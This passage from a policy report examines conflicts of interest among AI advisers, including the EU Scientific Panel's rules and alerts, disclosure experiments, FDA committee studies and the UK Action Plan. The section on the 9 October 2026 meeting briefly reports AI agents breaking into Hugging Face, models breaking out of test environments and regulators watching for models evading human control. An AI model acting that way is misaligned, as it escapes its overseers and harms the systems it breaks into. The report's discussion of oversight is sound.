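Several members used to work for AI companies. Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI until 2024, Jacob Hilton was a researcher there until 2023, and Karl Tuyls worked at Google DeepMind. The regulation sets no waiting period, so an engineer could apply a week after resigning from a company. It also does not restrict where members work after they leave the panel, though they must still keep the panel's information confidential. A former employee could still own shares in the company but would have to declare them.

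Having worked for an AI company does not make someone sympathetic to it. In 2024, for example, Hilton signed a public letter asking AI companies to let staff speak openly about risks. Former employees also know how the companies test and release models, which is hard to learn from outside.

The rule is harder to apply to members who work for organisations that test models. Hjalmar Wijk and Michael Chen have worked for METR, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research. Both organisations are independent of the AI companies but rely on them for early access to models. The rule covers the member, who may have no contract of his own if a company's agreement is with his organisation. Yet a company that disliked what he wrote for the panel could stop working with his employer. The AI Office can handle this case by case, because the regulation requires it to consider possible conflicts when it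 assigns work.

The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also hired METR and other outside specialists to help regulators notice signs that models were evading human control. The panel advises on testing methods, so Wijk and Chen could end up discussing METR's own work. The regulation covers a similar situation, in which the Commission hires a panel member to test a model. Officials must then check whether the member can still do their panel tasks impartially and, if not, give those tasks to someone else.

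Research funding can create less direct ties. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung has worked, and FAR.AI, which Adam Gleave co-founded, have received grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Members must declare the grants on the form, but not Moskovitz's investments. The link is too distant to count as a conflict under most rules, and there is no evidence that it has influenced anyone. Critics of an Anthropic investigation might still raise it, and their objection would be easier to answer if the Commission had already considered the link.

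### Qualified alerts

The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model, if it suspects that the model poses a specific risk to the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs the support of a simple majority, 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office must deal with it within two weeks of receiving all the information it needs. It can then demand documents from the company, test the model, call for changes, or have the Commission place the model in the systemic-risk category, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

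The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission's full powers to investigate began only in August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. Yet it appointed the panel ten months into that twelve-month gap, more than eight months after applications closed.

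The panel cannot force the AI Office to act on an alert. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why. This is a weakness, because an explanation would be most useful to the public when an alert is dismissed. The office does have to give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information. The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential parts, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as either. No alert seems to be public as of early December 2026, though the panel may have issued some without publishing them.

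The rules for getting evidence are stricter than the rules for sending an alert. Only the rapporteur, the person appointed to lead a particular task, can seek documents from a company, and only with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must also convince the AI Office that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and the two members assigned to help may see the documents, for a limited time.

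Suppose three members read a company's confidential test results and conclude that its new model can break into power companies' networks. To issue an alert, they need at least 28 more votes from colleagues who have not seen the results and may not be allowed to hear the details. Those colleagues would have to trust them or rely on public evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets, since a leak would be more likely if 60 people read the results. But it makes an alert hardest to issue when the evidence is secret, which is also when outsiders are least able to raise the alarm themselves.

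The pay rules might also discourage alerts. Rapporteurs and their helpers are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation covers only their expenses for that work. A professor with a full-time job may well put a paid opinion on testing methods ahead of an unpaid investigation.

### The Advisory Forum

Companies have seats on the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. The Act requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small companies with larger ones.

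| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 individuals | 174 members, plus five permanent bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies |
| Company staff | Barred if they work for an AI provider | Allowed |
| Subject | Mainly general-purpose models | The whole Act, including technical standards |
| Main power | Can send alerts and ask for companies' documents | Gives opinions when the Commission or national governments' AI Board requests them |
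| Published by law | Declarations of interests and most opinions | An annual report |

Campaigners doubt that the forum is balanced. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. ECNL is a civil society organisation that works on civic freedoms, and it has a seat on the forum. Its figure is a rough measure of balance, because it leaves out university academics, who also count as non-commercial, and because some trade associations are registered as non-profits. ECNL also complained that the Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members. By then officials had worked on guidelines for high-risk systems, and on a package of changes to the Act, without the forum's advice.

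The forum addressed these concerns partly through its choice of leaders. On 16 November 2026 members elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI for data analysis, represents commercial views. The members also adopted rules of procedure, almost six months after their appointment.

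Separating the panel from the forum makes it easier to judge advice than it was in 2018, when a sentence in the guidelines might have come from a philosopher, a retailer or a trade association. The forum openly mixes interests, while the panel presents its advice as independent, which readers can check against the members' declarations. The separation also removes a source of pressure, because companies do not belong to the panel and so cannot threaten to resign from it. A majority of the panel can also send an alert over the objections of the rest. Companies can still lobby the Commission directly, as they did while it was writing the AI Act.

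### The meeting of 9 October 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face days before the Commission's new powers took effect. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed cases in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

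The AI Office then included questions from the panel in its formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had to report every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the breakout had affected the EU, and how they had since changed their safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

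An outsider cannot tell which questions came from the panel, or whether the AI Office would have thought of them anyway. The Office would have benefited from help, since the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The panel has more experts than that, though they work for the unit only occasionally.

The incidents raised a legal question that the panel could not answer with its technical knowledge. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. If it does not, the Commission may have good evidence about an incident but no power to punish anyone for it.

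The panel first met in person on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on testing, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, and suggested topics of their own. They were still planning almost six months after their appointment, and no opinion or recommendation from the panel seems to be public yet. The 2018 group moved faster, publishing a full draft of its guidelines in six months, but the panel had no report deadline and had to assist a regulator during an active investigation.

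### What strict independence costs

The ban on company staff excludes the people with the most recent knowledge of how leading models work. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, could sit on President Biden's science council but not on the EU panel. The ban would also exclude a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who wanted to warn the Commission about her employer's next model. Former employees are a partial substitute, but their knowledge of training and testing goes out of date quickly. By the end of the panel's first term in 2028, Brundage will have been away from OpenAI for more than three years.

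The loss would matter less if the panel could see the models and documents for itself, but the panel depends on what companies give the AI Office and what the office decides to share. The Commission, unlike the British institute, can demand documents and access to models and can fine companies that refuse, but most panel members will never see what it obtains. The Commission can appoint individual members to test models on its behalf, which would give at least some of them direct access.

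For the panel's main task, the ban's benefits still outweigh its drawbacks. An alert could lead to an investigation of a particular company, and an employee of that company or a rival should not vote on the alert. The case for excluding company staff is weaker when the panel is working out how to test models in general. An engineer who has run hundreds of such tests could keep the panel from recommending something impractical, and she would have less to gain from the result.

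The regulation lets the panel hear from company engineers without giving them a vote. If at least three members ask, the chair can request a hearing with outsiders, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. Such a hearing would be more open than the workshops for the code, whose minutes went only to participants. The panel does not appear to have held one by early December 2026.

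## How well disclosure, recusal, divestment and waivers work

The seven cases used disclosure, recusal, divestment and waivers in different combinations. The table shows who applied them, what outsiders could see and what penalty existed.

| Case | Main tools | Who judged the conflict | What the public could see | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House adviser | Sales of some assets, waivers for others | White House lawyers, after consulting the ethics office | Two waivers, but not his total wealth or days worked | Prosecution, except for work the waivers covered |
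| National Security Commission on AI | Confidential disclosure | The commission's own staff | Working papers, after a lawsuit, but no financial forms | Prosecution, for narrow matters only |
| President's science council, 2026 | Probably confidential disclosure | The White House science office | Names and employers | Probably prosecution, for narrow matters only |
| Ian Hogarth, AI Security Institute | Divestment and recusal | The department's permanent secretary | A register of interests, 16 months after he started | Dismissal by the minister |
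| Matt Clifford, UK adviser and agency chair | A freeze on investments, recusal and one sale | The department's permanent secretary | An incomplete register | Dismissal by the minister |
| EU High-Level Expert Group | Declarations, and seats for open representatives of interests | Commission officials | Names and affiliations | Loss of the seat |
| EU Scientific Panel | A ban on working for AI providers, and declarations | The AI Office | Declarations, while members serve | Loss of the seat |

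In every case, the people who judged the conflict worked for the body that wanted the advice. None of these advisers appears to have faced prosecution or dismissal over a private interest. Clifford gave up his chair at ARIA, the research agency, but only after MPs objected to an arrangement that officials had approved. The cases can't show whether the tools worked or nobody looked hard enough, because nobody knows what Sacks or Hogarth would have advised without their private interests. Laboratory experiments and studies of drug committees come closer to an answer because they can compare advisers who have an interest with advisers who don't.

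### What disclosure does to advice

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes the best-known experiment on disclosure. It concludes that disclosure can leave the person who gets the advice worse off, because advisers who disclose exaggerate more and listeners do not allow for it enough. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full design. Of 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, 80 estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds each from about three feet away. The other 67 were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

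Estimators earned more for accurate answers. About a third of the advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and about half of these had that incentive disclosed to the estimator in bold type under their suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
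| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| How far it exceeded the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Cain and his colleagues had predicted that disclosure would increase exaggeration, because an adviser who expects to be doubted may exaggerate to compensate, and one who has given fair warning may feel less guilty about misleading someone.

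The evidence on advisers is stronger than on estimators. The drop in estimators' earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the rise in their answers fell well short. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice happened to push the average answer almost exactly to the true value. Estimators who knew about the conflict did worse only because their individual answers were further off in both directions.

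A second study fixed this by asking people to estimate the sale prices of real homes in Pittsburgh, with enough information to make a sensible guess. It paired 261 people for four rounds. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when the adviser disclosed a conflict. When Sunita Sah later repeated the house study, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing. She found that disclosure had little or no effect on the estimators' answers, but when she combined her results with the original ones, estimators were financially worse off with disclosure.

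Other experiments have had different results. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013), deceptive advice was as common with disclosure as without it. Some researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when listeners get feedback or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, because the advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value and some gave advice outside it. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the point is a good one for AI policy. If an adviser recommends too large a subsidy for data centres, nobody can prove it for years, and she may sincerely believe the figure was right.

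Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice rolls, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers won a prize only if the person chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll without disclosing their interest, 52% of people followed them, compared with 81% when they disclosed it. People said they trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they felt uncomfortable turning the adviser down, perhaps because a refusal would have looked like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when people chose in private, had time to think or learned about the interest from someone else.

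An adviser who mentions her shares at the start of a meeting and then makes her case puts the minister in an uncomfortable position. He would be better off learning about the shares the night before, in a note from an ethics official.

#### When advisers can avoid the conflict

In the experiments so far, researchers assigned advisers conflicts of interest that they could not get rid of. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) let advisers choose whether to have one. The advisers knew how many dots in a grid were filled in, and advised someone who could see only a corner of it. They could take a fee for an accurate answer, or the chance of twice as much if the other person's answer was far too high. The second option, which created the conflict, was chosen by 63% of advisers when they did not have to disclose their choice and 33% when they did. With disclosure, the average suggestion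 was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and 35% of the people advised got the answer right instead of 14%.

In a third experiment with 248 university alumni, 39% accepted the conflict when it would not be disclosed and 16% when it would. Among those who could choose whether to disclose, the rate was also lower, at 23%, probably because the other person would learn if they stayed silent.

Disclosure therefore seems to work mainly by discouraging advisers from having interests they would have to declare. That helps only if the adviser can still drop the interest and expects somebody to see the declaration. Some interests, such as a professor's past research funding, can't be dropped. Many of the American advisers filed confidential forms. Hogarth's and Clifford's public registers appeared after they had started work, so any early pressure came from officials who already wanted them as advisers.

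Disclosure also lets outsiders question whether someone should be advising at all. The experiments did not test this use, because only the adviser and the person advised could read the disclosure and act on it. A parliamentary committee objected two days after Anthropic announced that it had hired Clifford. The committee did not need to work out how much to discount his advice to question whether he should be giving it.

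### Recusal and waivers on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside scientists before approving some drugs. An official reads out the members' conflicts of interest, and the members usually vote on a single drug, so researchers can compare their interests with their votes.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings of FDA drug advisory committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict, and at 22%, more than half of the committee's members had one. The agency normally let people with conflicts take part. Members stepped aside only 22 times, about 1% of their attendances, and the transcripts include a reason for four of these.

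The researchers then analysed votes at 76 meetings about particular products. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely to support the drug than members without one. If the agency had excluded everyone with a conflict, the vote would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no meeting's result would have changed. The agency's supporters took this as proof that its conflict-of-interest rules worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*.

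Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, even though this was against the competitor's interest. Ties to the maker had no reliable effect, but the evidence on this came from only 11 meetings. People who work with drug companies may tend to think well of drugs, whoever makes them, or the results may be partly noise.

A committee meeting in 2005, just after the period Lurie's team studied, shows that conflicts can matter a great deal. The committee was considering whether three painkillers were too dangerous to stay on sale. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

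A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), helps to explain the difference. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only tie was to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of favouring that company as members with no ties, which would turn an even chance into 60%. Members who sat on that company's advisory board and no other company's had about five times the odds of members with no ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no clear bias.

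Stricter disclosure rules did little to reduce conflicts of interest on FDA advisory committees. In 2002 the FDA began to require details such as the value of each interest and whether it involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Compliance rose to nearly 100%, but Lurie and colleagues found little change in how many members had conflicts or stepped aside. The new policy did not require the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that gave it fell from 54% to 1%. The laboratory result was more encouraging, perhaps because scientists on these committees would have to turn down consulting work to avoid a declaration that rarely has consequences.

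#### When one rule affects every company

Pham-Kanter's finding about members with several ties is reassuring for drug committees. A new heart drug takes sales from existing ones, so an adviser paid by both its maker and a competitor has interests that roughly cancel out. In AI policy, an adviser's interests in several companies usually reinforce each other, because a rule that makes data centres easier to build helps most companies in a portfolio like Sacks's or Clifford's.

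The drug studies apply more directly when a government makes a decision about one company, as when the AI Security Institute tests Anthropic's models or the EU's Scientific Panel issues an alert. Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic shares and the panel's ban on company staff both remove the kind of tie that predicted votes in those studies.

Even the drug research is thin on questions that affect a whole industry. Lurie's team could analyse votes only on particular products, but found that members and consultants declared conflicts more often at general meetings (34% of attendances) than at product meetings (23%). Disclosure was also worse at general meetings, where the transcripts gave no details for 60% of the conflicts, compared with 14% at product meetings. The FDA's 2002 policy did not cover general meetings. Section 208, the US criminal law on conflicts of interest, has a similar gap for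 advice on broad national strategies, which is mostly what AI advisers give.

Nobody could currently repeat these studies for AI policy, because most advisers either work by consensus or speak to leaders in private. Researchers would need records of what each adviser recommended before a decision and what interests that adviser had at the time.

### Whether selling the shares is enough

No study appears to have compared an adviser's recommendations before and after the adviser sold a conflicting holding. The closest evidence comes from the advisers without a conflict in the coin experiment, whose suggestions were within a dollar of what they privately believed. They were assigned to that group at random, so they were presumably no more honest than the others. Removing the incentive eliminated most of the exaggeration, while advisers who kept the incentive exaggerated whether or not they disclosed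 it.

The comparison slightly overstates how well divestment works, because the students had no previous involvement with coin jars. An investor who sells his AI shares still has the friends and opinions he gained while he owned them. He may also expect to buy into the industry again when he leaves. The British terms for Hogarth capped his sale price but could not remove that expectation.

American tax law makes divestment more expensive for part-time advisers than for full-time officials. A full-time official who must sell assets to avoid a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into government bonds or approved funds, but special government employees cannot. If the adviser with an $8 million stake in a start-up had paid almost nothing for her shares, she could owe about $1.9 million in federal tax when she sold them, whereas a waiver would cost her nothing. The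 government could extend the tax benefit to special government employees without weakening any ethics rule, which would make divestment, the strictest tool, cheaper for the people most likely to need it.

### Who keeps track

Any of these tools can fail when nobody knows who the advisers are or how long they have worked. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Workforce* (2016) examined the records of special government employees who, as Sacks later did, worked as experts or consultants outside committees and boards. It put their number at 1,138 at the end of 2014, about 3% of all special government employees.

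The health department reported four such people to the Office of Government Ethics for 2013 but told the auditors that it had 609. It said that 609 was right and could not explain the lower figure. If so, the government-wide total for that year should have been about 1,120, not 515. But 609 may also have been wrong. The department's personnel office counted 500 to 600 of these experts at the FDA every year, while FDA officials knew of only one and said that most of the agency's special government employees sat on committees. The two offices seem to have disagreed about who belonged in the category, and the auditors could not establish a reliable number.

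The ethics office was supposed to ask for an explanation when an agency's figure changed by 20% or more in a year. But it did not check every agency's data, and the discrepancy was still unexplained when the auditors found it. GAO looked at how five agencies counted the 130 days these employees may serve. Four left the counting to supervisors, and the Justice Department let employees count their own days. The National Science Foundation had the best system, which warned the supervisor and the personnel office when someone had nearly used up their expected days. With a similar system, the White House could have answered the question that members of Congress asked about Sacks in 2025.

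The ethics office had found no problems specific to this group of experts in 23 reviews of large agencies, which is some evidence that most of them behave properly. But the office reviews agencies' ethics programmes and leaves investigations of individuals mainly to the agencies' inspectors general. The office can order an agency to correct its procedures, and tell the president and Congress if the agency refuses. Neither the office nor the agency can find that someone has broken the criminal law on conflicts of interest, so they have to refer the case to the attorney general. For a White House adviser, the strongest sanction in the table therefore depends on an official appointed by the president they both work for.

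### The executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they would advise senior leaders on targeted projects and help the army find technical solutions quickly. Three more joined in June 2026, and their companies now hold billions of dollars in defence contracts between them, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. The Navy has started a similar programme, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

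The Army initially said that the executives would not make decisions about contracts. But *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the Army had almost no systematic oversight of possible conflicts and had not clearly required recusal from future defence business. Section 208 already required the executives, as officers, to stay out of particular matters that affected their own finances, but the Army had not explained how it would ensure that they did.

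A year later the Army gave a much clearer answer. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2026) that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They also file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each assignment, according to Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*. Reviewing each assignment is better than relying on a general promise to step aside, because someone other than the adviser checks for conflicts before the work starts. Outsiders still can't verify these reviews, because the Army does not appear to have published the disclosures or a list of assignments.

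Sankar's case shows a drawback of strict recusal. An Army official said in January 2026 that Sankar could not deal with any AI programme as a reservist, but had been very helpful on managing talent. Sankar runs technology at a company that sells AI software to the military, so the rule probably prevents a serious conflict of interest. It also means that the Army recruited one of the best-informed people on military AI and can't consult him about it. His advice on personnel may be useful, since he has hired many engineers, but the Army could have found a recruitment expert who doesn't own shares in a defence contractor.

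The rule is harder to apply to Sam Pullara, who joined in 2026 from the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures. In the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, he named AI, cyber defence and large computer systems as the Army's most pressing technical problems. A lawyer reviewing his assignments would need an up-to-date list of the companies in those fields that the firm has invested in, and of their competitors. If the list is long, he too may end up advising on personnel instead.

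### Interests that the rules miss

#### The next job

Conflict-of-interest rules cover a future job only once it is fairly definite. An ethics agreement published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics for one nominee applies section 208 to any organisation with which the nominee is "negotiating or has an arrangement" about employment, so an adviser who only hopes that a company will hire her next year has nothing to declare.

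*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year. The lobbyists were no less skilled than before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. The figure comes from former congressional staff and may not apply to AI advisers, but it suggests that a new employer would pay most for someone whose contacts are still in government, which is a reason to delay advisers' moves to such employers.

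Unlike career officials, part-time advisers can use their contacts without leaving government, and they can take what they have learned back to their own company the same week. The ten-week restriction on Clifford could not prevent this, although the freeze on his AI investments helped.

#### Philanthropic funding

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Critics said the fellows would draw legislators' attention to catastrophic risks and away from present harms. They also argued that fear of catastrophe encourages licensing rules, and that these rules would protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder. Horizon replied that it did not direct the fellows'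 work or promote particular policies.

Both sides could be right. A funder doesn't need to give instructions if it can choose people who already share its concerns, and a congressional office may still welcome a free expert who understands the technology. The fellows had no obvious financial interest in the outcome, so a rule about shareholdings would not apply. A useful declaration would name the source of their salaries and the funder's other interests in the field.

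Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) measured a similar problem on FDA drug committees, which include patient and consumer representatives. Their paper, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from a drug company. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. Many of these affiliations did not come up at the meeting. Members had to report such ties to the FDA under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the disclosure form. The agency can let members with these ties take part, and does so at 27% of meetings, but it has never published these permissions.

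The study shows how much a disclosure form can miss when it covers mainly personal income, but not that the money changed any votes. A patients' group might support a drug because its members need it. The same count for AI advisers would require finding out who funds their universities, charities and research institutes.

#### Colleagues and friends

Advisers also have loyalties that involve no money. Several members of the EU's Scientific Panel come from the same research centre, and Clifford and Hogarth were business contacts. A member may hesitate to criticise a colleague's method, or may find a familiar argument more convincing. Cain and Banker argue that most bias is unintentional, which would make it hard for an honest adviser to notice. There is little direct evidence on how much such loyalties affect government advice.

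Recusal would not work well for this because nearly everyone in a small field knows everyone else, but a second opinion might. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues report, people took a single piece of biased advice almost at face value, whether or not the adviser had disclosed an interest. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict, but only if they received both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the interest, and could see that the biased advice was clearly biased. A prime minister could meet the first two conditions by asking a career official to comment on an adviser's proposal before deciding. The third is difficult to meet on a subject where experts disagree for honest reasons.

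### Do strict rules drive experts away?

The main argument against stricter rules is that the people with the most conflicts also know the most. Congress created the category of special government employee to attract such people, and the FDA has sometimes had to do without them. When one of its committees discussed whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, no cardiologist was present, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Congress relaxed the agency's conflict rules in 2012. In AI, few people have trained a leading model, and most of them own shares in the company where they trained it.

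Some evidence suggests that experts will accept stricter conditions than governments assume. When the FDA surveyed its committee members in the early 2000s, more than three quarters approved of disclosing more than the agency then required in each of six financial categories. Hogarth gave up his Anthropic shares to chair a British taskforce, and the EU filled all 60 seats on its Scientific Panel despite the ban on company staff. But this evidence covers only people who agreed to serve, and nobody counts the engineers who read the conditions and never applied. The FDA committee members were also mostly doctors and scientists with consulting fees, not founders with their whole fortune in one company.

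The muraglitazar meeting also shows a way round the problem. Drug committees regularly hear from people who have no vote, including an industry representative and the company's own scientists. The agency can also invite other specialists to speak, so the committee need not have lost the cardiologist's knowledge. The EU's Scientific Panel can similarly hear from company engineers. This would not satisfy a president who wants private weekly advice from someone he trusts. The case for requiring an adviser to sell their holdings is strongest for such a post, because nobody else hears the advice and so nobody can correct it.

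## How much influence part-time advisers have compared with career officials

A part-time adviser's private interests do harm only if the advice changes what the government does. Between advice and policy, career officials draft the rules, find the money and check what the law allows, and they carry on the work after the adviser has left. The evidence from AI policy suggests that part-time advisers have the most influence over what a leader pays attention to, and much less over what the government does. That evidence is patchy, because governments rarely publish what they would have done without the adviser.

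### Three accounts of science advice

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the committees that advise American regulators on chemicals and drugs. The science rarely settled questions such as how much of a chemical is safe, so advisers not only supplied facts but also negotiated with officials over which parts of a question were scientific and which were policy.

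The independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also had to make policy judgments. They required developers of the most powerful models to assess loss of control in every case, but moved large-scale discrimination to an optional list. The experts could defend this on scientific grounds, since there is no standard test for whether a general-purpose model will cause discrimination across a whole society. But tests for loss of control were also immature in 2025, and assessing that risk stayed compulsory. Deciding how serious a risk must be before companies have to assess it without a good test is a policy question. If Jasanoff is right, the Commission could not have avoided giving the experts some say over it, even if it had asked them for purely technical advice.

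In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts. Suppose a president asks whether to restrict exports of AI chips. A pure scientist publishes research on chips and takes no part in the decision. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as how quickly a particular chip can train a model. An issue advocate argues for one policy, and an honest broker sets out several policies and their likely effects. Pielke thought the first two roles are useful only when people mostly agree on what they want and the facts are fairly certain. In AI policy, neither is usually true. He also warned about experts who claim to give neutral answers while arguing for a policy.

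David Sacks was an open issue advocate on how long the US government should have to review new AI models. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that it considered overseeing leading models before their release. Sacks had left his post two months earlier but still had direct access to Trump. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Trump watered down a plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders objected. They argued that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could slow American companies while China raced ahead. The order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

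An honest broker might have compared a 90-day review of every leading model, a 30-day review, and a longer review limited to models that did well on hacking tests. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Sacks's advocacy would matter less if someone with equal access to Trump had presented the other options to him, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

The Norwegian scholars Cathrine Holst and Anders Molander argue in *Public Deliberation and the Fact of Expertise* (2017) that democracies need experts, but most people can't judge directly whether an expert is right. Institutions therefore have to check experts indirectly. They can regulate how experts behave, arrange the conditions in which they reach a judgement, and have others review the result.

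The EU's Scientific Panel does well on behaviour, because it requires declarations and bans company staff, and fairly well on conditions, because its members come from many countries and disciplines. It is weakest on review. The evidence behind a warning may stay secret, and the AI Office does not have to explain why it dismissed one, so an outside scientist may be unable to tell whether the panel was wrong or the office ignored good advice.

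### How to measure influence

Ministers have often picked one person to write or promote a policy. Ruth Levitt and William Solesbury of King's College London studied these "policy tsars" in 2012. They found that British ministers had appointed more than 260 since 1997, about 17 a year, and called for more transparency. Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, is a later example.

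The simplest measure of a tsar's influence is how many of their recommendations the government accepted, but this can be very misleading. An adviser can influence a policy by getting a leader to take up a question, drafting the text, persuading the government to adopt it, or making sure that departments carry it out. At each of these stages, officials might have done the same thing without the adviser.

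Suppose the adviser from the earlier example, who owns 2% of an AI start-up, recommends a subsidy for chip factories, cheaper electricity for data centres, a computing grant for universities and a new visa for engineers. The government accepts all four, but later drops the cheaper electricity because it would raise household bills. The finance ministry had already budgeted for the computing grant, and officials had drafted the visa rules before she arrived. Her adoption rate is 100%, but she changed only one policy, the chip subsidy, which might also raise the value of her shares.

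The hardest part of measuring an adviser's influence is finding out what would have happened without the advice. A recommendation that repeats existing policy is almost no evidence of influence. Useful evidence includes plans from before the appointment, early drafts of the advice, recommendations that the government rejected, and cases in which a government changed course after the advice.

### The test applied to the UK Action Plan

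#### Who set the agenda and wrote the text

Ministers had chosen the subject before Clifford started. In his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), Keir Starmer wrote that his government had commissioned Clifford within days of its election. The word "opportunities" in the title also indicated what he should look for. The government would probably have published some AI strategy without Clifford. Critch and Luke, in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, list AI initiatives under Theresa May, Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak, and describe years of ambitious but short-lived and poorly evaluated plans.

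Clifford finished his review in September 2024, more than four months before the plan was published, so departments had time to comment on the text. No comparison of the September and January versions seems to be public. If the government had made Clifford remove recommendations it disliked, only acceptable ones would remain, and the acceptance rate would be weaker evidence of his influence than if it had changed nothing.

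#### What the government accepted

The government announced that it would take forward all 50 recommendations, but in its detailed reply it agreed to 47, a count that the law firm Wiggin also gives. It partially agreed to two, on a copyright-cleared data set of British media and on using the immigration system to attract AI graduates. On the remaining one, a reform of copyright law to make it easier to train models, it said only that it had launched a consultation.

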